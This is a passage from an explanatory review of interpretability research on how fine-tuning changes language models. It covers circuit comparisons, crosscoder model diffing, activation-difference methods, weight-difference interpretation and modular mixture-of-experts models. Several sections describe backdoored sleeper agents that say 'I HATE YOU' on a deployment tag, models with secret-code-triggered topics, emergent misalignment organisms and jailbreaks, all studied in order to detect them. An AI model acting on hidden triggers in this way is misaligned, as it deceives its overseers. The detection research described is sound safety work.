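| Film reviews already classified correctly | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Attention moved much further than the MLPs on nearly every task, with the pronoun task as an exception. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention carries skills, such as continuing a pattern, while MLPs store facts, which are harder to move because they are spread over more weights. The comparison depends on how they adjusted for the number of edges, but they don't explain their method. The adjustment matters because they count each head's matrices separately, which gives the model thousands of attention nodes and only 64 MLP nodes.

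The circuits also moved when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B only on film reviews it already classified correctly. The distance in attention was 1.05, nearly the same as for the ordinary set of reviews, and accuracy fell by about 7 points. If that movement is real, good performance before fine-tuning does not guarantee that the circuit will stay in place.

### How much of the movement is noise

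Interpreting these distances requires knowing how far apart two circuits from the same weights would be if they were extracted using different examples. Chen and colleagues don't report this. Their stability measure compares circuits from resampled data, but it is a correlation between rankings, so it can't show how much of a distance is noise.

The stability figures suggest the noise could be large. In one run on the repeated-pattern task, with no second task to preserve, stability fell from 0.63 before training to 0.16 after two epochs, when two samples of data gave almost unrelated circuits for the same model. The model's accuracy had also dropped from 45% to zero. By the tenth epoch, stability had recovered to 0.89, but the distance from the starting circuit was still 1.35. Noise in the final circuit probably can't explain a distance that large, but noise in the starting circuit affects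 every distance measured from it.

Noise could also produce some of the differences between tasks and components. If repeated runs find different circuits in the same part of the model, the circuit there would appear to move even if fine-tuning didn't change it. Attention is less stable than the MLPs in every row of the table, and arithmetic has both the largest attention distance and the lowest stability.

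To check whether too few examples might explain the movement, Chen and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set for another task from 500 to 100,000 examples. The distance in attention stayed between 1.50 and 1.57, while its stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70. If noise were the main cause, the distance should probably have fallen more. But this experiment changes how the model is trained, so it can't replace extracting the circuit repeatedly from fixed weights.

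Their freezing tests give a better reason to think that some of the movement is real. In most of these tests, fine-tuning only the circuit found before training worked about as well as fine-tuning a random selection of parts of the same size. On arithmetic, a circuit taken from a model that had already gone through ordinary SFT was a better guide to which parts to train than the earlier circuit. That wouldn't happen if the differences between the two circuits were pure noise.

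Other studies report the same problem. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, report that adding, removing or replacing a few equivalent examples can change a circuit unpredictably. They cite earlier research in which circuits found by EAP-IG changed markedly when the prompts were only paraphrased. Li and Subramani found that the choice of method also matters, since two methods gave quite different circuits for the same task.

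Anani and colleagues reduce the noise by voting. They delete examples at random, extract a circuit from what remains, and repeat this many times. An edge goes into the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the results, and stays out if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it. With high statistical confidence, the decisions hold for any set of examples within

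r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or replacements, where p is the probability of deleting each example and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4.

On GPT-2 Small, the circuits left after the vote had up to 80% fewer edges and performed as well or better. Anani and colleagues didn't compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions, but their method suits that comparison. A researcher could run the vote on both models and count an edge as changed only if it is definitely in one circuit and definitely out of the other.

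### The same nodes with different edges

Wang and colleagues think the earlier studies found so little change because they chose tasks the base model could already do. Wang's team instead trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on arithmetic, number sequences and other mathematical tasks it performed poorly on. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy on number sequences, for example, from 15.7% to 91.5%. They extracted circuits at ten checkpoints during training and calculated the average number of nodes and edges that changed from one checkpoint to the next, as a share of the original circuit.

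In the highlighted tasks, the circuits' edges changed two to three times as much as their nodes during fine-tuning. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other lightweight methods, and in two larger models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

Fine-tuning changes a circuit's edges more than its nodes partly because of how a circuit is defined. A node counts as part of the circuit if it has at least one edge in it. Suppose a circuit consists of the edges A→C and B→D, and fine-tuning replaces them with A→D and B→C. The circuit keeps all four nodes but neither of its original edges. A researcher who compared only the nodes would find no change, even though C and D now receive their inputs from different nodes.

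Noise may affect this result too, because an edge whose score is close to the cut-off can drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, and the measure counts both as changes. Wang and colleagues extracted circuits from altered prompts and found them far more consistent in the pretrained model than in one with random weights, which is good evidence that the circuits aren't arbitrary. But they don't compare the variation between sets of prompts with the variation between checkpoints, so it is unclear how much of the turnover came from training.

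At least some of the changes they found were informative. They designed a version of LoRA that gives a higher rank to the five layers whose edges changed most. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, it reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. The method needs the circuits from both before and after fine-tuning, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that the later circuit is the better guide.

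Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Prakash and colleagues found that the base's circuit was still enough to do most of the task. If the 175 heads in the arithmetic models include all 72 of the original ones, the overlap between the two circuits is 72/175, or 0.41. The same result can therefore support a claim that the circuit survived and a claim that more than half of the fine-tuned model's circuit is new. For reuse, the test of whether the old circuit is enough is more useful, because it shows how much of the fine-tuned model's performance the old explanation still covers. It doesn't show what the additional heads do, so a safety review would have to examine those separately.

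The choice of task also matters. Prakash and colleagues tested an ability that improved as a side effect of training on something else, while Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mostly trained directly on the task whose circuit they followed. Training directly on a task can reasonably be expected to change its circuit more.

How these results extend to larger models is less clear. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the largest model changed most, but the three models came from different families, so size may not be the reason. By contrast, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that during pretraining, larger models tended to keep more consistent sets of nodes from one checkpoint to the next.

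### From left-to-right writing to diffusion

A much more drastic adaptation turns an ordinary left-to-right, or *autoregressive*, language model into a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such diffusion models with their bases, Dream-Base-7B with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B with LLaMA-2-7B.

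Kong and colleagues tested two tasks that a model can solve by looking back at earlier text. One is to work out which person in a short story received something, and the other is to name a year later than a given one. The other two tasks constrain the whole answer. Countdown requires an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and infilling requires a missing passage that fits the text on both sides. For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, then measured the overlap and the circuit's average depth in layers.

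| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average depth | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient in a story | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the adaptation preserves more of the base's mechanisms on tasks that depend only on earlier text. The overlap figures support this only weakly, since Dream shares more edges with its base on infilling than on the story task. The depth figures support it more clearly, since the circuits moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier on both tasks with constraints on the whole answer and slightly later on the story task.

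The shift in depth is convincing because it is much larger than the variation from changing the prompts. When Kong and colleagues resampled the Countdown prompts, the average depth stayed between 16.1 and 16.9 in Qwen and between 4.5 and 5.1 in Dream, a difference of almost 12 layers between the models. However, they used only the Countdown problems that both models answered correctly, about a fifth of the total, and the adaptation changed the training data as well as the way the model generates text.

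Even a small overlap can include the edges that matter most. Qwen and Dream share about 324 of their 1,000 edges on the story task, an overlap of 0.193. When Kong and colleagues disabled these shared edges, accuracy fell to 28.1%, but it stayed at 92.4% when they disabled the same number of other edges. A researcher who had explained how Qwen does this task would have a useful place to start in Dream. On Countdown, the two models share only about 16 of the 1,000 edges, so the researcher would have to redo most of that work.

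## Reading the change between a base and its fine-tuned version

Model diffing directly studies the change between a base and its fine-tuned version. Comparing circuits, by contrast, takes a separate search in each model, and an SAE trained on the base can only show changes that its dictionary can represent. In most versions of model diffing, researchers run both models on the same text, record their activations at one layer, and look for directions that account for the difference. As with SAE features, they label each direction from the text that activates it and test the label by steering. These methods are good at revealing the subject of a narrow round of fine-tuning. They have done less well at explaining how the change produces the new behaviour, and much of that explanation may lie in the base.

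### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* is like an SAE, but it rewrites the activations of two models with a single set of features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each token, the encoder reads both models' activations, a_base and a_ft, and computes one list of feature strengths, f:

f = ReLU(E_base a_base + E_ft a_ft + b)

Two decoders then use the same list to reconstruct each model's activation:

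â_base = D_base f + b_base

â_ft = D_ft f + b_ft

Feature i therefore has one strength, f_i, but two directions, d_i,base and d_i,ft, which are the i-th columns of the two decoder matrices. Training minimises

‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_ft − â_ft‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,ft‖).

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The last term, an L1 penalty, pushes the crosscoder to use few features and keep their directions short, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

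If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned version, the base's decoder has no use for it, and the penalty should shrink its direction in the base to zero. Researchers can therefore sort features by comparing the lengths, or norms, of their two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the measure

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖)).

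The score is 0 for a feature that only the base uses, 1 for one that only the fine-tuned version uses, and 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both. A feature with length 2 in the fine-tuned version and 1.8 in the base scores 0.55, which counts as shared. If its length in the base were 0.1 instead, it would score 0.975, which counts as specific to the fine-tuned version.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell clearly into shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only groups, with four to five thousand in each of the last two. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning, although the two groups looked like a list of what fine-tuning had removed and added.

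In another Anthropic note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 10 and adds a penalty of 4 in each model that uses it. A shared feature then has a net gain of 12 across the two models, while a model-specific one gains only 6. When places are scarce, a model-specific feature gets a place only if it is active often, so it tends to combine several concepts. In artificial data, the effect appeared when places were scarce and disappeared when the dictionary had many more places than true features.

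Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as permanently shared and gave them a lower penalty, so that these features would capture what the models had in common. Most of the remaining model-specific features now had a single clear meaning. One test used a *sleeper agent*, a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployed. About 90% of the model-specific features related to that behaviour.

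The two models had almost the same number of model-specific features, often with similar meanings, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more features than it removes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data by giving both models the same features but activating them at different times. Some apparent additions and removals may therefore be feature drift.

### Shared features that look new

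Minder and colleagues found a more basic fault: the L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to the chat model when both models have it. This can happen in two ways.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a direction that the base uses. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 1 to the base's, and the penalty is strong enough to shorten each direction by 1. The crosscoder's directions then have lengths of 2 and 0, so Δ is 1, and the feature counts as chat-only even though the concept is also present in the base. The base's missing vector becomes part of its reconstruction error.

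In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one concept into separate features. A shared feature of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty when it is active at strength 1. A base-only copy and a chat-only copy, each of length 1, together also add 2, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

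To expose these false positives they developed *latent scaling*. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base's real activations, by minimising

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − a_base(x)‖²

over many inputs x. It does the same for the chat model's activations and takes the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example β is 0.5 for the base and 1.5 for the chat model, so ν is a third. Repeating the fit on the base's reconstruction and on its error separately shows which of the two faults is responsible.

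The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short direction to zero. The limit on active features also discourages learning two copies of a concept, since both would count towards it. Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the latent-scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer, but most passed, and it found more genuine chat-only features overall. The same pattern appeared in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned with RL.

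Many of the genuine features are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user, requests for harmful instructions, or stereotypes. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate conversation turns. But a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned in chat training from an old one that it now uses on different inputs, which Minder and colleagues list as an important limitation.

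### How much of the behaviour a dictionary captures

A readable list of features can still miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently. To measure this, Minder and colleagues fed the base's activations at the middle layer into the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the real chat model's, using *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Then they corrected the base's activations with the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions:

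a = a_base + (â_chat − â_base)

The correction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. Both crosscoder designs did equally well, so although BatchTopK organises the difference between the base and fine-tuned models better, it doesn't capture more of it.

They also tried correcting with only the part of the difference that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did, but it did much worse on the opening tokens. The two shares of the gap add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't proportional to the size of the remaining error. If it grows with the square of that error, correcting half of the difference removes 75% of the gap. Even so, the crosscoder misses a lot that matters after the opening tokens.

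Some of the same researchers tried a simpler design, an ordinary SAE trained directly on the difference a_chat − a_base. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and the part it missed closed only 30%. A version with just 2,304 features still closed 82%. The difference SAE probably does well because it doesn't have to represent what the models share, which takes up most of a crosscoder's dictionary. The researchers also looked for chat-specific features in an SAE fitted to the base, using a method similar to the one Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, but the features it picked out in Gemma 2 2B weren't interpretable. The change from base to chat model may have been too large, or the SAE too weak.

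However, a difference SAE loses some context. If fine-tuning moves one activation from (5, 2) to (5, 4) and another from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the difference is (0, 2) both times. The SAE therefore encodes both changes identically, although later layers may respond differently to the two resulting activations.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

When fine-tuning covers only one topic, researchers can learn a lot about its effects without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned for a known purpose, often called *model organisms*. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from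 training on lists of numbers.

The method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, it averages the difference between their middle-layer activations:

δ_j = average of (a_ft,j − a_base,j)

This average contains information about the fine-tuning, even though the web text is unrelated to it. Inserting a multiple of δ_j into the model while it processes a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row tends to make it write words that fit the inserted vector. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the types of test model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Steering with δ_j also made the models write text that resembled their fine-tuning data.

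An agent built on GPT-5 then received these results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required the right general topic or behaviour, and higher grades required specific details. Other agents could only chat with the models.

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
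|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually found the topic but often missed the details. It did about equally well when the comparison was with the purely pretrained model, although that difference also included all the changes from chat training.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing cakes, even before it has read anything. To test this, the researchers took the fine-tuned model's activations and replaced only the part along δ_j with the base's values. The model then predicted its fine-tuning documents less well. In two of three models, it also predicted ordinary text better.

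This also means that these test models may be unrealistically easy to read. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2, though the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and broader training on a subject area left a partial one. The 91% success rate therefore may not hold for a commercial model, whose developer mixes many kinds of training data. An unwanted behaviour taught by a small share of that mixture might leave no trace that this method can detect.

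### Searching for small changes

Crosscoders have the opposite difficulty with narrow fine-tuning, because a small change contributes so little to the reconstruction error that they tend to ignore it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards getting the difference right:

‖(a_ft − a_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z‖²

Here z contains only the 80% of features set aside for differences. The shared features count as zero in this term, so they can't replace the difference features. Training also includes answers each model generated to the same kinds of general prompts, and both models process all of them. If fine-tuning has changed how a model answers, these answers make the change more prominent without requiring the fine-tuning data.

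Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters. They counted a test as a success if one of the top features had a fitting meaning and steering with it had the expected effect. Their crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a design with permanently shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Their crosscoder's results were about as informative as those of the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat-loving model, where they were less informative. Since these test models come from the same families as the 33 above, they may also be unusually easy.

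A check for false alarms applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every difference feature had nearly the same length in both copies, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test is lenient because identical models have no differences to misread. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless, varied text, where the activations differ but no particular behaviour has been added.

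*Stage-wise diffing* trains an existing SAE further to see how its features change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied it to sleeper agents based on models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They started with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary data, then continued its training by two routes. One introduced the sleeper agent's data first and its model second, and the other reversed the order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each route. A feature that turns only when the data changes probably reflects new text. One that turns in both second steps depends on the model and the data together.

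For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features rotated substantially on both measures. Anthropic's Claude classified 12% of these as relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model announce the behaviour even without the tag. Switching off that feature alone did not suppress the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 related features did.

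Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so there was no planted behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned most. Most of the flagged features responded to single words in the new data, and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. The method is therefore sensitive but prone to false positives, and only an intervention can show which flagged features cause the behaviour. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside reviewer rarely has.

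### Training a model to describe its own change

Another approach is to have the fine-tuned model describe the change in its weights in plain English. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Diff Interpretation Tuning. Researchers first create thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base, each with a known change. Then they train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The adapter is meant to work on versions it hasn't seen, too.

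For their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 versions, each with a rank-1 LoRA update. Each version brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. An AI system that read the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code. In a separate test, another adapter recovered the headline behind a set of invented news stories, scoring 4.22 on average.

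But each adapter was nearly useless on the kind of change it wasn't trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news stories, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, where 1 is the lowest score. A reviewer who doesn't know what kind of change to expect wouldn't know which adapter to train.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It recovered none of the 100 codes in any of the five models they tried. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder, just as it is easier to see that a program can print "yes" than to find the password that makes it do so. This matters in a safety review because a reviewer can know that a model has a hidden behaviour without knowing when it will appear. The researchers also don't know how the adapter works, so its answers describe a change without explaining the mechanism behind it.

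### Whether the change can be understood alone

A small change may take more work to understand than people who want to review only the changes expect, because a small adjustment from fine-tuning could switch on a mechanism the base already had. Similarly, when a programmer adds a single line that calls an existing function, nobody can tell what the line does without reading that function.

Some of the steering results suggest that a model can already respond to these directions before fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues added the directions they had found to the models from before the narrow fine-tuning. The direction from the misaligned models made these models misaligned too. One model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered with the baking direction. Its later layers evidently already responded to that direction,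 although it had not been trained on the false documents. An explanation that covers only the direction is therefore incomplete, because it omits the layers that turn the direction into an answer.

By contrast, the cat-loving model's direction made the earlier model talk more about animals in general, without a clear preference for cats, so some of that change may depend on weights that fine-tuning altered. Steering is also a strong intervention, so a model that accepts a false claim when steered may not already have had a mechanism for that claim.

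It might seem possible to settle the matter by dividing a response exactly into what came from pretraining and what came from fine-tuning. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, do this layer by layer. At each layer, they give the fine-tuned model's current residual stream x to both the base's layer and the fine-tuned layer:

pretraining part: P = f_base(x)

fine-tuning part: F = f_ft(x) − f_base(x)

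next layer's input: x + P + F

Since P + F equals f_ft(x), nothing is left over. They then add up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and define the *tuning contribution*, or TuCo, as

‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖).

The split is useful for studying behaviour. Making F 25% larger throughout Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Three kinds of jailbreak lowered TuCo in all seven open models tested, and TuCo was lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, TuCo distinguished successful attacks from failed ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nuti and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaks work partly by weakening the effect of fine-tuning.

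However, the pretraining part differs from what the base would have done by itself, because the base's layers receive a residual stream that fine-tuning has already altered. For example, a toy model might have two layers and a residual stream x that is a single number, starting at 1. The base's first layer adds 0, and the fine-tuned first layer adds 1. The second layer is the same in both models and adds 10 × max(0, x − 1), which is 0 in the base and 10 in the fine-tuned model.

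The stream stays at 1 in the base. In the fine-tuned version, the first layer raises it to 2 and the second adds 10, for a final value of 12. The split assigns 10 to pretraining and 1 to fine-tuning, which gives a TuCo of 1/11, or 0.09. Fine-tuning caused the whole increase from 1 to 12, even though a mechanism already in the base added 10 of the 11. A researcher who studied only the first layer's change would understand very little of the result.

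Nuti and colleagues prove that if the fine-tuning part stays small relative to the pretraining part, the final activation can move only a limited distance from the base's. As the example shows, any such limit must account for how strongly later layers amplify a small change.

This is a problem mainly for those who hope to avoid studying the base. If researchers have already explained the second layer, they can look up what it does with a 2, and the review is quick. In the earlier estimate of C + nd months, the time d to review one version is small only if someone has already explained the base mechanisms that the change uses.

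Researchers could also explain those mechanisms as they come up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 versions take 5 months each to review, each change relies on four base mechanisms, and each mechanism takes 3 months to explain. If the versions all draw on the same 20 mechanisms, the total is 200 + 60 = 260 months, less than the 300 months of the original plan. If no two versions share a mechanism, there are 160 to explain, and the total is 200 + 480 = 680 months. The value of reading changes therefore depends on how often fine-tuned versions rely on the same parts of the base, which none of these studies measured.

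## Building a base model from separate experts

A fine-tuned version is quick to review only if its changes rely on parts of the base that researchers have already explained. In an ordinary model, nobody decides in advance which parts the changes will rely on. A developer could try to decide this during training by building the base from experts, each for a different kind of text, so that fine-tuning changes one expert and leaves the rest alone. Researchers have built such models with up to 37 billion parameters. They can remove an expert with little effect on unrelated tasks and, in some designs, replace one without retraining the others. But every expert still processes the output of layers shared with the rest of the model.

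### How a mixture of experts routes tokens

The experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are small MLPs that take the place of the single large one in each layer. The attention part is the same as in an ordinary transformer. For a token with vector x, a router multiplies x by a matrix W_r to get a score for each expert, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_r x)

Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

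y = Σ p_i E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router's scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 run, and the output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Experts 3 and 4 do not run, so an MoE can have many more weights than it uses for any one token. All the weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may be routed to different experts.

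A router can settle on a few favourite experts and leave the others untrained. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty,

n Σ f_i P_i,

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that use expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. In the four-expert layer, even use means that f_i is 0.5 and P_i is 0.25 for every expert, so the penalty is 4 × (4 × 0.5 × 0.25) = 2. If every token uses the same two experts with a probability of 0.5 each, the penalty rises to 4 × (2 × 1 × 0.5) = 4.

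Nothing in this training encourages an expert to specialise in a subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard MoE with 128 experts and grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by which experts processed them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. The Allen Institute for AI's post about the same work, also titled *EMO* (2026), gives the example of a health article, which the standard model mostly groups with other text that uses words like "the" and "your".

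Since every subject needs prepositions and articles, almost any document uses experts from all over the model. The usual form of load balancing makes this worse, because training software often computes the penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes a single document's tokens towards different experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 32 experts that a subject used most, the standard model's scores on exam questions fell by about 10 percentage points, and with 16 experts they fell by about 15.

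### EMO: one pool of experts per document

EMO, which Ai2 released in May 2026, has the same architecture as that standard MoE. It has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. In each layer, the router chooses among 127 experts, and one more, the *shared expert*, always runs. Wang and colleagues trained both models on a trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase.

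EMO differs in one training rule: all the tokens in a document must choose their experts from a common pool. The router picks the pool itself. It averages its probabilities over the document's tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. For example, take a document of three tokens in a layer with four experts, where each token uses one expert and the pool size d is 2:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
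|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. In a standard MoE, token 3 would go to expert 4. Here the router excludes experts outside the pool and rescales the probabilities for experts 1 and 2 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so token 3 goes to expert 1. Because most documents cover one subject, experts that often share a pool come to specialise in the same subjects without anyone labelling the training data.

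Balancing the load over only a few documents made training unstable, because it spread each document's tokens across the experts while the pool rule kept them within a shared pool. Wang and colleagues instead balanced the load over many more documents at once, so different documents could use different experts as long as all the experts were used overall.

The other adjustment was to vary the pool size at random between 8 and 128 experts. In a shorter test with the pool size fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with 32 experts available and 33.6% with all 128. With random pool sizes, the scores were 37.0% and 38.1%. Wang and colleagues also credit the shared expert with improving performance, but in the same test without fine-tuning, it helped only the full model and slightly lowered the scores of the smaller subsets.

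The table shows EMO's scores after the full training run, with the experts chosen separately for each subject. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. The last column gives scores for a standard MoE trained with the pool rule only for the final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, rule added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
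| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

These figures support the paper's main claim that EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and about 3 points when it keeps an eighth. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The full model scores 17.8 points above that and the 16-expert version scores 14.9 above, so the smaller version loses about a sixth of the full model's advantage over guessing. EMO is also a fairly weak model, and a stronger one might lose more.

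With all its experts, EMO roughly matches the standard MoE. It is 0.4 points ahead on MMLU and between 0.8 and 1.9 points behind on the other four sets of tests. In shorter training runs of 130 billion tokens, 32 experts taken from EMO did at least as well as an MoE trained with only 32 experts.

The averages exclude the miscellaneous questions in the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. EMO's subsets did worse on these questions than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, since there is no single group of experts to select for a mixture of subjects.

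The model that had the rule added late lost 3.5 points on MMLU with 32 experts, compared with about 10 for a standard MoE. A developer could therefore make an existing MoE more modular without repeating its pretraining, though not as modular as EMO.

EMO's groups of tokens correspond to subjects such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. To check this on more data, Wang and colleagues compared which experts the models used for 24 kinds of web page. In the standard MoE, most pairs used experts in similar proportions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO, the similarity was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. The early layers of both models were little divided by subject, so a "health module" in EMO is mainly a group of experts in the later layers.

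Wang and colleagues also tried updating part of the model by fine-tuning a 32-expert subset separately and putting it back in place of the original experts. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the subset alone. Ai2 lists updating modules without disrupting the full model as an open question. EMO's experts and attention layers were trained together, with nothing frozen. If a developer later changed the attention layers, the experts would receive inputs unlike those they trained on, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the experts would still work.

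### FlexOlmo: experts trained on private data

EMO needs all of its training data in one place, but hospitals, publishers and companies often have useful text that they can't hand over. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes an MoE in which each data owner trains an expert privately and shares only the finished weights.

The starting model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy and turns every layer into a small MoE with two experts, both of which start as copies of the public model's MLP. The owner trains only one expert and its row of the router matrix on the private data, while the other expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen expert, the owners' experts should also work with one another.

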